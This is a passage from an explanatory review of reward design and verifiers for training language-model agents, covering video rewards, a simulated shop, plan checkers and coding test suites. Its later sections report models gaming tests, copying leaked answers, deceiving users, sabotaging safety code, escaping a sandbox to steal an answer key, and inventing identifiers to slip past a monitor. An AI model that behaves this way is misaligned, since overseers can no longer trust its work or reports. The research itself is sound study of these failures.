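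0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × precision + 0.2 × fidelity.

Exact match is 1 if the whole path equals the best path and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of the best path that the ball completes before its first wrong step, and fidelity measures how well the maze stays the same. A ball that takes six of ten steps correctly in an unchanged maze earns 0.5.

| Training | Exact path | Goal reached | Precision |
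|---|---|---|---|
| Example clips only | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| + judge | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| + exact match only | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| + combined reward | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Training against the judge made the policy worse. According to Liu and colleagues, the ball moved smoothly along plausible but wrong paths, and the judge rewarded motion that looked purposeful. In one example, it gave full marks to a clip with visible glitches and reported none. The experiment used a single small judge, so a stronger one might have done better.

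Checking only the final position would also have been misleading, because the ball reached the goal about equally often before and after training with the combined reward, while the share of exact paths nearly doubled. In Liu and colleagues' results, rewarding exact matches alone provided most of the improvement, although they argue that such matches are too rare to teach the policy much on their own.

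The combined reward also has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues included fidelity because a policy could otherwise clear a path for the ball by removing walls. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes, exact solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, but fidelity fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. They do not explain this drop. Fidelity has a weight of only 0.2, so losing 21 points lowers the reward by about 0.04, much less than a policy gains by solving more of the puzzle.

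Rewards for visual consistency can also give credit to a clip in which nothing happens. A motionless ball in an unchanged maze earns 0.2, as much as a ball that immediately goes the wrong way. The risk is greater with the reward that Liu and colleagues designed for robot navigation, which compares the generated clip with a recording. It gives a weight of 0.5 to the similarity of corresponding frames, 0.3 to the first and last frames, and 0.2 to whether the scene changes at the same pace. If the recorded frames have an average similarity of 0.85 with the opening frame, the last one has a similarity of 0.7, and the scene changes steadily, a clip that only repeats the opening frame earns about 0.78 out of 1. The trained policy did not freeze, since the errors in its implied routes were about half those of the original generator. But a policy that starts out with poor motion could easily raise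 its reward by producing still clips.

Most prompts for video have no best path or recording to compare with, so developers use learned reward models. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had people pass or fail individual videos for physical plausibility and deformed subjects. They then tested how well reward models separated passing from failing videos made by newer generators. Seven existing models scored between 44% and 72%, although two of the low scores are partly due to models giving many videos the same rating. The researchers' own model scored 80%, but it had the advantage of training on the same kind of labels. Those labels were uncertain, since agreement among five annotators was only 77% on single videos and 55% on comparisons of two.

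Lian and colleagues also trained HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, once against their own reward model and once against the motion-quality score of VideoAlign, an earlier reward model. On a benchmark for the realistic depiction of people, the generator scored 0.843 before training, 0.870 after training for motion quality and 0.900 after training with their model. Training for motion quality raised the motion-quality score from −0.10 to 0.16, while training with their model raised it to 0.33. The researchers show clips in which the generator trained for motion quality still produces impossible movements and deformed bodies. These are selected examples, and the benchmark concerns people rather than physics, so the size of the improvement in physical plausibility is uncertain.

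Part of the new model's benefit came from training it on pairs of good videos that should score about the same. Reward models usually learn only that a good video should score higher than a bad one, so they can give a few good videos extremely high scores. When Lian and colleagues added the new pairs, accuracy rose only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but the trained generator's score for depicting people rose from 0.869 to 0.900. The researchers attribute this to smaller advantages for the top videos in each GRPO group, which weakened the policy's incentive to imitate whatever had produced an exceptional score.

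## Plans and their delayed consequences

An agent (a language model that acts through software tools) changes what happens next, so a decision that looks good on the day can cost money weeks later. A verifier that scores each decision separately may reward such a decision even if it measures the immediate effect correctly.

### A shop run for ninety days

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated produce wholesaler where a language model does the buying for 90 days. Each store sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers, called accounts, at agreed prices. The model starts a new conversation every morning and can consult only the business records and its own notes. It orders from suppliers and decides which accounts to protect against shortfalls. If the stock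 doesn't cover a protected account's order, the simulator buys the missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

Some of the costs appear late. An empty shelf leaves no record of the shoppers who wanted the product, so the sales figures understate demand. In some quarters, accounts that receive short deliveries order less afterwards, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce those accounts' orders by two thirds. In others, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The simulator grades the quarter once, at the end, by the change in the value of the business. It deducts the cost of leftover stock the store can't sell in time and a reserve for orders that disappointed accounts will no longer place, so a model can't improve its result by neglecting stock or accounts in the final days.

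In their first attempt at training, Bansal and colleagues rewarded a single skill, reordering onions after the store had run out. The reward compared the margin from one morning's order with the margin from a fixed buying rule. Training reliably raised this reward on the training store, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other stores. The researchers do not report how large these changes were.

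The score ignored several links between decisions. Suppliers charge extra for orders below a minimum weight, so the cost of ordering onions depends on what else is on the truck. Produce keeps for several days, so today's order affects what the store marks down or throws away later in the week. All purchases, including the emergency ones that protect accounts, draw on the same cash. The reward favoured large orders of one product, and in early prototypes the storage dock had no room for up to 306 cases a quarter.

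The shared cash is an example of the competition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled, because spending it on onions raised the score while keeping it to protect accounts did not. A more accurate estimate of the onion margin would not have helped, because the losses arose in other products and on other days.

### Scoring to the end of the quarter

Training a model to imitate successful buyers also failed. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B on 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs of leading models. The fine-tuned model was much better at predicting such calls, but when it ran a store from day 60, it broke down before the end in 17 of 24 attempts and never beat the original run. It may have failed because the public records omit the reasoning behind the calls.

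The researchers then used the recorded runs as starting points. They restored a store to its state on a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, continue to the end of the quarter four times. The continuations had the same past as the recorded run and faced the same random events afterwards. A continuation earned 1 if it finished the quarter with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage was

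(reward − mean reward of the four) / (mean reward of the four).

If one of four attempts succeeds, it therefore gets +3 and each failure gets −1. As in GRPO, a group with equal rewards provides no learning signal, and this happened for 8 of the 16 starting states.

In one example from day 80, a continuation had the highest operating gain of its group, $7,135, and would have ranked first on that measure alone. But it bought 3,458 kilograms of produce in the last five days and had to write off $808 of unsold stock. Its final result of $6,276 was below the recorded run's $6,576, so its advantage under this score was −1.

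Scoring the whole outcome makes credit assignment harder because the score doesn't identify which decisions caused the result. Every token the policy writes over 5 to 30 mornings gets the same advantage. In one group that started on day 66, the only successful continuation began protecting all accounts on day 82 and kept spoilage low, but its poor orders got the same +3 as these good decisions. Starting all attempts from the same state removes differences in their past, but separating good from bad decisions within a successful run still takes many samples, and this training used only 64 continuations in total.

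The researchers also tried profit in dollars as the reward, counting a run that crashed as a loss of about $65,000. Their method calculated each continuation's advantage by subtracting the average result of the other three in its group. If three continuations lose $20,000 each and the fourth crashes, each survivor is compared with an average of −$35,000 and gets an advantage of $15,000 despite its poor result. In the experiment, the survivors in such groups had an average advantage of about $15,000, even though some were more than $3,000 behind the recorded run. Over four updates, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the win-or-lose reward. The two methods also calculated advantages differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

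Bansal and colleagues tested the policy trained with the win-or-lose reward on a store not used in its training. The policy lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, while the untrained model with the same instructions lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the improvement is uncertain. Behaviour changed more clearly. The trained policy withdrew protection from accounts 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model, and lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, compared with three for the untrained model.

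Protecting accounts was expensive because the policy didn't hold enough stock. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, which made a profit of $1,969 on the same store. About 90% of the policy's emergency spending occurred while wholesalers were offering suitable goods on credit. This may be partly due to the researchers' instruction to hold no more of a product than the store could sell before marking it down.

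Better instructions improved results more than reinforcement learning did. On the store used for development, the instructions raised the average result from −$8,599 to +$1,216, partly by preventing crashes, and training then raised it to +$2,419. The gain from training depends on counting one crash of the untrained model as a $25,000 loss. Among completed quarters, the untrained model averaged $3,279, more than the trained model.

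A reward scored to the end of the quarter includes the costs that the onion score left out, but the researchers never compared the two rewards directly. Training started no earlier than day 60, so it gave no direct practice with decisions whose effects take more than a month to appear. The final training run cost $606 in computing, and the whole program of training full buyers cost about $6,500.

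### Graders that read whole trajectories

Coding agents have test suites, but many other tasks have no simulator or program that can determine the outcome. Developers then need a reward model or judge that can assess a trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories, to test this ability. For each pair, the reward model or judge must choose the better of two attempts at the same task with the same tools.

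About 70% of the trajectories are unaltered attempts by various language models. Another 22% are good attempts in which a language model made small changes to the text that the user sees, leaving the tool calls and results unchanged. Simple rules produced the remaining 8% by inserting faults, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call. Language models scored every trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded doubtful cases and any pair whose scores disagreed with a separate direct comparison. People also checked 291 pairs. Two annotators agreed least on complex planning, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

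The table gives the range of accuracy for each type of grader. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of grader | All categories | Hard planning over several turns | Refusal of unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only give a score | 52.8–69.2% | 49.1–66.2% | 49.0–58.5% |
| Reward models that also write a critique | 65.0–66.5% | 58.8–62.1% | 56.6–62.4% |
| General language models as judges | 50.7–70.0% | 36.2–68.8% | 40.7–84.8% |

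No judge was best in every category. GPT-5 led on refusals with 84.8% but scored 45.8% on hard planning over several turns. That category has only 73 pairs, so GPT-5's score there is consistent with guessing. Several of the judges, including Qwen-Plus, the most accurate overall, had also generated some of the trajectories, which could have affected their choices.

According to Wang, Hu and colleagues, accuracy is fairly stable for inputs shorter than 4,000 tokens but drops sharply beyond 32,000, where several graders do worse than chance. This drop is probably based on few cases. The average trajectory is below 7,000 tokens in every category and the longest has fewer than 30,000, so only a judge that reads two at once can receive an input that long. On trajectories with more than 30 turns, judges were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% on those with the fewest turns, while score-only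 reward models fell to 52.0%. The difficulty for judges may therefore come more from the amount of text than from the number of steps.

Some errors recur across judges. When a user changes a request partway through, weak judges often prefer a trajectory that carries out the old request well over one that follows the new request. Judges also give credit for tool calls when a direct answer would do, and for retries that repeat a failed call unchanged. If such a judge supplied the reward, padding a trajectory with tool calls would raise a policy's score.

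Wang, Hu and colleagues used five of the graders to pick the best of four attempts by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on another test of tool use, but they did not train a policy. Picking at random scored 49.3%, picking with Qwen-Plus as the judge scored 55.1%, and always picking the best attempt would score 61.5%, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain. The test measures whether the agent calls tools correctly, not whether its plan is sound.

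### Formal plan checkers

A program can check a plan exactly if someone describes the task in a formal language. The usual choice is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes as a standard way to represent states, actions and goals. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. The checker starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, tests the preconditions and applies the effects. It then tests whether the goal holds.

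Suppose blocks A, B and C stand on a table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. An agent may move only a block with nothing on top of it. Moving B onto C and then A onto B passes every test. In the opposite order, the second action fails because A is already on top of B. The checker finds the fault and the step where it occurs, even if the agent's explanation of the plan is convincing.

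As with Lean, the hard part is translating an ordinary request into the formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety in agents' plans, and identified this translation as the main bottleneck. It reports that more than 90% of language models' translations have correct syntax, but that only 24.8% to 34.2% have the right meaning on *Planetarium* (2024), the one benchmark with such figures for PDDL. The lower figure is for GPT-4o, whose descriptions looked valid in 94.4% of cases, and the higher is for the best fine-tuned model.

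The Planetarium results are two years old and cover only three kinds of puzzle. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that six models translated more than 92% of video game testers' goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Those models had to translate only the goal, whereas Planetarium also requires the objects and the initial state. A poor translation doesn't prove that a model plans badly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) claims in its title that the best models have nearly caught up with specialised planning software.

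If a task is translated incorrectly, the checker accurately judges plans for the wrong task. Suppose the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on another block, but the translated goal says only that A must be on B. A plan that puts A on B and leaves B on the table then passes. Some translation errors can be detected by checking whether a plan that solves the original task also reaches the translated goal. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) does this with VAL, a standard plan checker, while a model is still writing the goal. This test catches a goal that the correct plan fails to reach, but it misses an omitted condition, because a plan that builds the whole tower also puts A on B. Comparing the meaning of the translation with a reference catches omitted conditions, where such a comparison is available. *Grounded Evaluation and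 Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) makes this comparison in three planning domains and checks only the structure of translations in three others.

Formal checks can still be useful when nobody has verified the translation. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, GPT-5 translated plans and rules for a model checker, a program that searches for violations of a rule. The checker's results on whether plans followed the rules had an F1 score of 96.3%. However, the verified systems in the survey handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, far fewer than the shop's buyer takes in a quarter. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of seven of their nine main claims as very low, and a repeated search found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

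### Plans that are mostly right

Developers can also avoid translation by generating tasks together with the code that checks them. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, an agent searches databases of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a multi-day schedule with an itemised budget. A language model converts the schedule into a fixed format, and a program checks it.

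The program tests eight aspects of feasibility, including opening hours, travel times and cost calculations, and each contributes one eighth of the commonsense score. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets all the user's requirements and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two, while case accuracy counts only plans that are perfect on both.

GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort had the best composite score for travel, 85.8%, but only 35.0% of its plans were perfect. These results date from January 2026 and cover older models than those in the shop study. Much of the gap arises because a perfect plan must satisfy all eight feasibility aspects and all of the user's requirements. The model satisfied 88.5% of the feasibility aspects and met all of the user's requirements in 83.3% of plans. If these successes were independent, 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or 31%, of plans would be perfect,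 which is close to the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning produced perfect plans 22.7% of the time, about twice what the same calculation predicts, so its errors tended to occur in the same plans.

If the composite score were used as a reward, a nearly correct plan would earn almost as much as a correct one. A plan that satisfies the user's requirements but schedules two visits at the same time fails one of eight aspects and earns 0.94. GRPO can then reinforce unusable plans when a group contains no perfect one, as it can with PRoSFI's partial credit for unverified steps. If three plans in a group of four earn 0.94 and the fourth earns 0.75, each of the three gets an advantage of +0.58. Rewarding only perfect plans would never reinforce an unusable one, but models that produce no perfect plans would learn nothing. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, had a case accuracy of zero for travel,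 despite a composite score of 38.9%.

Faults in a plan often involve several decisions at once. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, each of which could contain several errors. In the 80 travel attempts, they counted 101 failures to coordinate the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities. They also counted 86 failures to respect limits that the user had not mentioned, such as booking a flight for four when only two seats were left. In the 60 shopping attempts, coordination failures were again the most common, with 52 cases, such as choosing products that were cheap individually but missing the best combination with coupons.

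### What a valid plan can lack

A checker like VAL accepts a plan if it works in the situation described, but doesn't assess how well it would work if something unexpected happened. Suppose one buying plan keeps little stock, earning $100 when deliveries are on time and losing $200 when they are late, while another keeps a reserve and earns $80 either way. If one delivery in five is late, the first plan averages only $40, but it earns more than the second four times out of five. A reward for beating a reference run that keeps a reserve would therefore favour the first plan, despite its lower average.

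The reward in the shop records whether a continuation beat the recorded run, but not by how much. The trained policy had fewer very bad quarters than the untrained one, so there is no sign that training made it more reckless. But its stock remained low, averaging 0.89 days' supply when suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver. After one supplier on the test store became unreliable, the policy increased that supplier's share of its orders from 66.8% to 74.6%, even though its notes recorded that 15% to 20% of orders were being cancelled. The alternative suppliers took two days to deliver, and the policy had too little stock to wait that long.

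Resource use is easier to include, but only if someone decides which resources count. The plan for the tower of blocks would still be valid if the agent first moved A onto C and back to the table. DeepPlanning checks what a trip costs, but not how much work the agent does to plan it. At high effort, GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per travel task. It took nearly ten times as many turns as GPT-5.1 for a 12.7% better result. Models that made more tool calls generally scored higher, so judges that give credit for tool use are relying on a real correlation, but it doesn't hold in every case. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher with reasoning on than with it off, yet made fewer calls, 72.9 per task instead of 79.5.

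A finished plan also gives little evidence of whether the agent will change it when circumstances change. Bansal and colleagues tested this by running each store under different conditions that looked identical on the first day. They compared the conditions because a model may change its behaviour for unrelated reasons. Between days 14 and 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of account orders that it protected by 13.2 percentage points in quarters where short deliveries drove accounts away. The share rose by more in normal quarters, 25.6 points, so the first increase is not evidence that the model learned from losing accounts. None of the nine models in this analysis showed a clear response to the loss of customers over that period, although GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were already protecting almost all orders by day 14.

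The models often recorded a problem without acting on it. In 323 quarters in which short deliveries reduced later orders, they noted this connection 69 times but protected all accounts within three days only 12 times. The researchers replayed 50 cases in which a model had noted that it should restock a product, this time placing the orders. Quarterly value rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, so the notes were worth following. A judge that read only the notes would reward a model for correctly diagnosing a problem even if it did nothing about it.

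Checking each action as it happens doesn't give the agent a new plan either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, partly because agents invented user identifiers to get around the checks. Another system, which replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, raised GPT-5's task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. The survey found no system that responds to a violation by rewriting more than a single action in the plan.

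## Code that passes its tests

Developers usually train coding agents against test suites. Like a plan checker, a test suite can establish that a result works in the situations someone described, but maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a review in which maintainers judged patches that had already passed the tests.

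### What maintainers turned away

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Maintainers decide which patches a project merges into its main code.

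The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. 265 patches had passed the tests, and 31 had failed, which METR included to see how often the tests reject good work. Those 31 covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those problems, so false negatives were rare.

Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste. To estimate how much, METR resubmitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, the corrected rate is 50%.

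After this correction, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged the patches for about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

The published error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from 47 human patches. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 55% and 81%, and the gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and exaggerate the gap. But METR asked them not to require patches to include their own tests, which favoured the models.

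METR recorded the main reason for each rejection. Some patches were false positives of the test suite because they didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the project. Other patches worked, but the maintainers objected to verbose code or to a style that ignored the project's standards. For example, a patch might copy twenty lines from an existing function instead of calling it. The code would behave the same either way, but anyone who later fixed a bug in those lines would have to find both copies.

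More patches passed the tests with Claude Opus 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the merge rate hardly changed, because many of the additional passing patches fell short only on code quality. A reward based on the tests would have counted all of those passes as improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the maintainers comment, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review also covers only one benchmark, one way of running the agents, and models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers did not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, so the review does not show what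 effect training against the verifier has, and the gap may have existed before such training.

### Training against weak tests

Tests that accept wrong programs are common in the collections that developers train on. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites Rajan's audit of two public collections, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, which found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Rajan proposed measuring the consequences directly by training on faulty and on repaired tasks with the same amount of computing, and Zhang ran a version of this experiment.

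The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 further tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct by GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the verifier and five times with the new tests in their place. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main analysis in writing before seeing the results. Under this plan, a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as no meaningful harm.

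On 292 exercises outside the training set, the policies trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on their lead. During training, the weak tests had given 8.37 points more reward than the stronger ones. A developer who watched only the reward from the weak tests would have overestimated how well the policy had learned to program, but the policy was hardly worse than one trained with the stronger tests.

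Zhang could predict which exercises were more likely to produce undeserved reward. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the starting model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the new ones. On the 77 exercises where this share was above zero, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the new tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Developers could run the same check before training to repair the worst tasks first.

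The stronger tests also contain errors, so a program that fails them isn't necessarily wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned reward and failed the new tests, and classified 48% as wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a test that rejected correct code or supplied an input the exercise didn't allow. The estimate started at 69% and fell each time Zhang added rules to exclude such cases. Two other small models gave similar results.

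| Model | Correlation of the advance check with undeserved reward | Truly wrong share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 63% |

The outcome was milder than in the arithmetic experiment where a verifier rewarded the word "python" and accuracy collapsed. A policy can write "python" in answer to any question, but the errors in MBPP's tests have no such common trigger. The exercise with the most truly wrong programs produced 55 of them, all different. In most cases, the starting model already made the same kinds of mistake. For the main model, the share of rewarded programs that failed the new tests did not grow, even when training continued to 800 steps. These findings agree with the idealised policy, which keeps rewarded outputs in their original proportions.

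The weak tests sometimes pushed the policy in the wrong direction. In 11.9% of the GRPO groups that contained a passing program, every passing program failed the new tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that were probably wrong. In an analysis that was not preregistered, policies trained with the stronger tests scored 1.6 points higher than those trained with the weak tests on held-out exercises of the leaky kind, and about the same on the others. This lead is weak evidence of harm, because five exercises account for 60% of it and it did not replicate cleanly in the other two models.

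Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and a few hundred training steps. A stronger policy might find and repeat errors that these policies made only by chance. The experiment does not address the style complaints in METR's review, because both sets of tests check only behaviour.

### Strict tests and more self-testing

Training a model against a strict test suite can improve habits that the suite doesn't measure. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active at a time. Each coding task gave the model a real repository and a change request written by an expert. The model earned reward only if its patch passed every hidden test, including tests of the new behaviour and of existing features.

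After training, the model solved 92.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark of the same type, up from 86.9%. It also wrote its own test or scratch file more often (in 32.6% of attempts, up from 14.3%) and ran tests after its last change more often (in 91.9%, up from 83.9%), though the reward did not depend on either habit.

In one task, the model had to read login settings from a new configuration entry. The untrained model used a constant that pointed to an older name for the entry. It ran the existing tests, none of which covered the new setting, and reported that the change worked. The trained model made the same mistake, but then wrote a temporary test that failed, found the cause and corrected the code.

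Mehta and Chen attribute the new habit to the all-or-nothing reward. Their method subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, so if two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75. When writing a test helped an attempt pass, training reinforces both the testing and the correction, as the covariance rule predicts.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Mehta and Chen trained no model against weaker tests, so they can't show that strictness made the difference. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, the score rose by about as much as on SWE-bench Pro V2, with a wider margin of error, but the share of attempts in which the model wrote its own files rose only from 82.6% to 85.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, the score did not improve (73.3% before training and 72.8% after). Both authors work for Surge AI, which built the training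 tasks.

A maintainer may never see that a model tested its own code. In the login example, the model deleted its test once it passed, so the project gained a working feature but no test to catch later changes that break it. METR's maintainers had to overlook missing tests, but in ordinary work a maintainer might reject a patch for lacking them. Mehta and Chen did not measure readability or conformity to project conventions.

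In another of their experiments, they trained a separate copy of the model to answer questions about PDF documents and tested it on simulated office tasks, which it had never practised. It completed 8.0 percentage points more of them than the untrained model, partly because it looked up data that the untrained model guessed. But the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. They trained a third copy on office-type tasks, with a reward that dropped to zero or below for forbidden changes, and it broke rules less often than before training (32.5% compared with 37.3%).

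### Patches the agent did not work out

Adding tests doesn't help when an agent can find the solution. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a model from Xiaomi, reports that agents sometimes found the published fix for a bug and built their patch from it. Such a patch passes any sound test, and it might satisfy a maintainer, since the project has already merged something like it. But the reward trains the agent to search for existing answers, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

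Such faults are widespread. An audit for *Avalon-M1* (2026) found 60 training environments (simulated workplaces where agents practise) that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, often by accident in feedback or error messages. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from the MiMo collection, the finished code was still in the repository. In response, the MiMo developers screened the environments, monitored training and added examples based on the observed cheating to an earlier stage of training.

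Language model judges can detect some cheating that tests miss. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by writing the expected results into the program. They compared three ways of detecting the cheating against human review. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, while extra tests hidden from the agent improved detection only slightly. Developers could add a judge to the test suite, though a model trained against the judge might learn to make its cheating less obvious.

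### How far the habit spreads

A model that has learned to cheat on some coding tasks may also cheat on new ones. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable checks, the model attempted unfamiliar tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. No solution that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was cheating. Earlier training meant to give the model a stable character did not prevent the cheating.

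How readily reward hacking spreads from one problem to others depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and had trouble getting Qwen 3 models to hack through reinforcement learning. When they used supervised fine-tuning instead, gpt-oss models extended the hacking to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Many experiments on reward hacking use Qwen, so this difference matters when interpreting their results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that learned exploits transfer only in limited ways, but that other models can learn them by training on the outputs of a model that has them.

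In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about ways to cheat and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive users about its goals and sabotage code for safety research. Both of these further effects were much weaker when the training prompt explicitly allowed cheating. Since the model cheated either way, the deception and sabotage evidently depended partly on whether cheating counted as breaking a rule.

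In 2026 Anthropic repeated the study on a larger scale, using faults from its own training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that an internal review in April flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, for reasons ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. In February, the company had already discarded three days of training for its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many caveats to raise a reward meant for honesty, as one would expect from a reward for hedging that doesn't depend on whether the hedge is justified.

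Researchers then trained an Opus-class model, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 real environments that they knew to be exploitable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model later committed much more serious misconduct in simulated security tests. It broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. The model never made such attacks before this training, and Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

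The model trained in Anthropic's experiment appeared aligned when no grader was visible and it had nothing to gain from misconduct. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this with earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code made it hostile in ordinary conversation. In Anthropic's model, the misconduct spread from graded tasks to other graded tasks. For instance, the model refused to help a user plan a terrorist attack, but could be made to comply with such requests when the prompt announced a grade and the grader was visible.

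The result is a warning about a kind of training that nobody intends to carry out. The researchers chose the 80 environments for their faults, and another language model simulated the outcome of every action in the security tests. The comparison with the starting model also can't separate the effect of the faults from the effect of so much additional training. Separating them would require training a copy of the model on repaired versions of the same environments. Anthropic suspects that faults it failed to remove contributed to real incidents with its models in 2026, but it does not regard them as the only cause.

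A more general name for this pattern is reward-seeking. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, used the term in July 2026 for a model that represents what its grader rewards and adapts its behaviour to match. The grader may be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. The definition applies whether the grader's approval is the model's final goal or a means to another, such as avoiding changes to itself. Versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward. OpenAI separately found that reasoning about the test situation increased as it trained o3 and later models for capability.

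A reward-seeking policy could write readable code only when it expected someone to assess readability. An audit like METR's would then overestimate the quality of the policy's everyday work, unless the policy couldn't tell the audit from ordinary use.

### Rates in current models

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing comparisons of how often leading models cheat. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

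The spread shows that current training methods can produce models without frequent cheating, though the comparison can't show which developer's methods made the difference. The rates don't measure how often a model cheats on everyday tasks. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs of the same few scenarios. A different selection of scenarios could change both the rates and the ranking. A model that hardly ever cheats may still write working but untidy patches like those METR's maintainers rejected.

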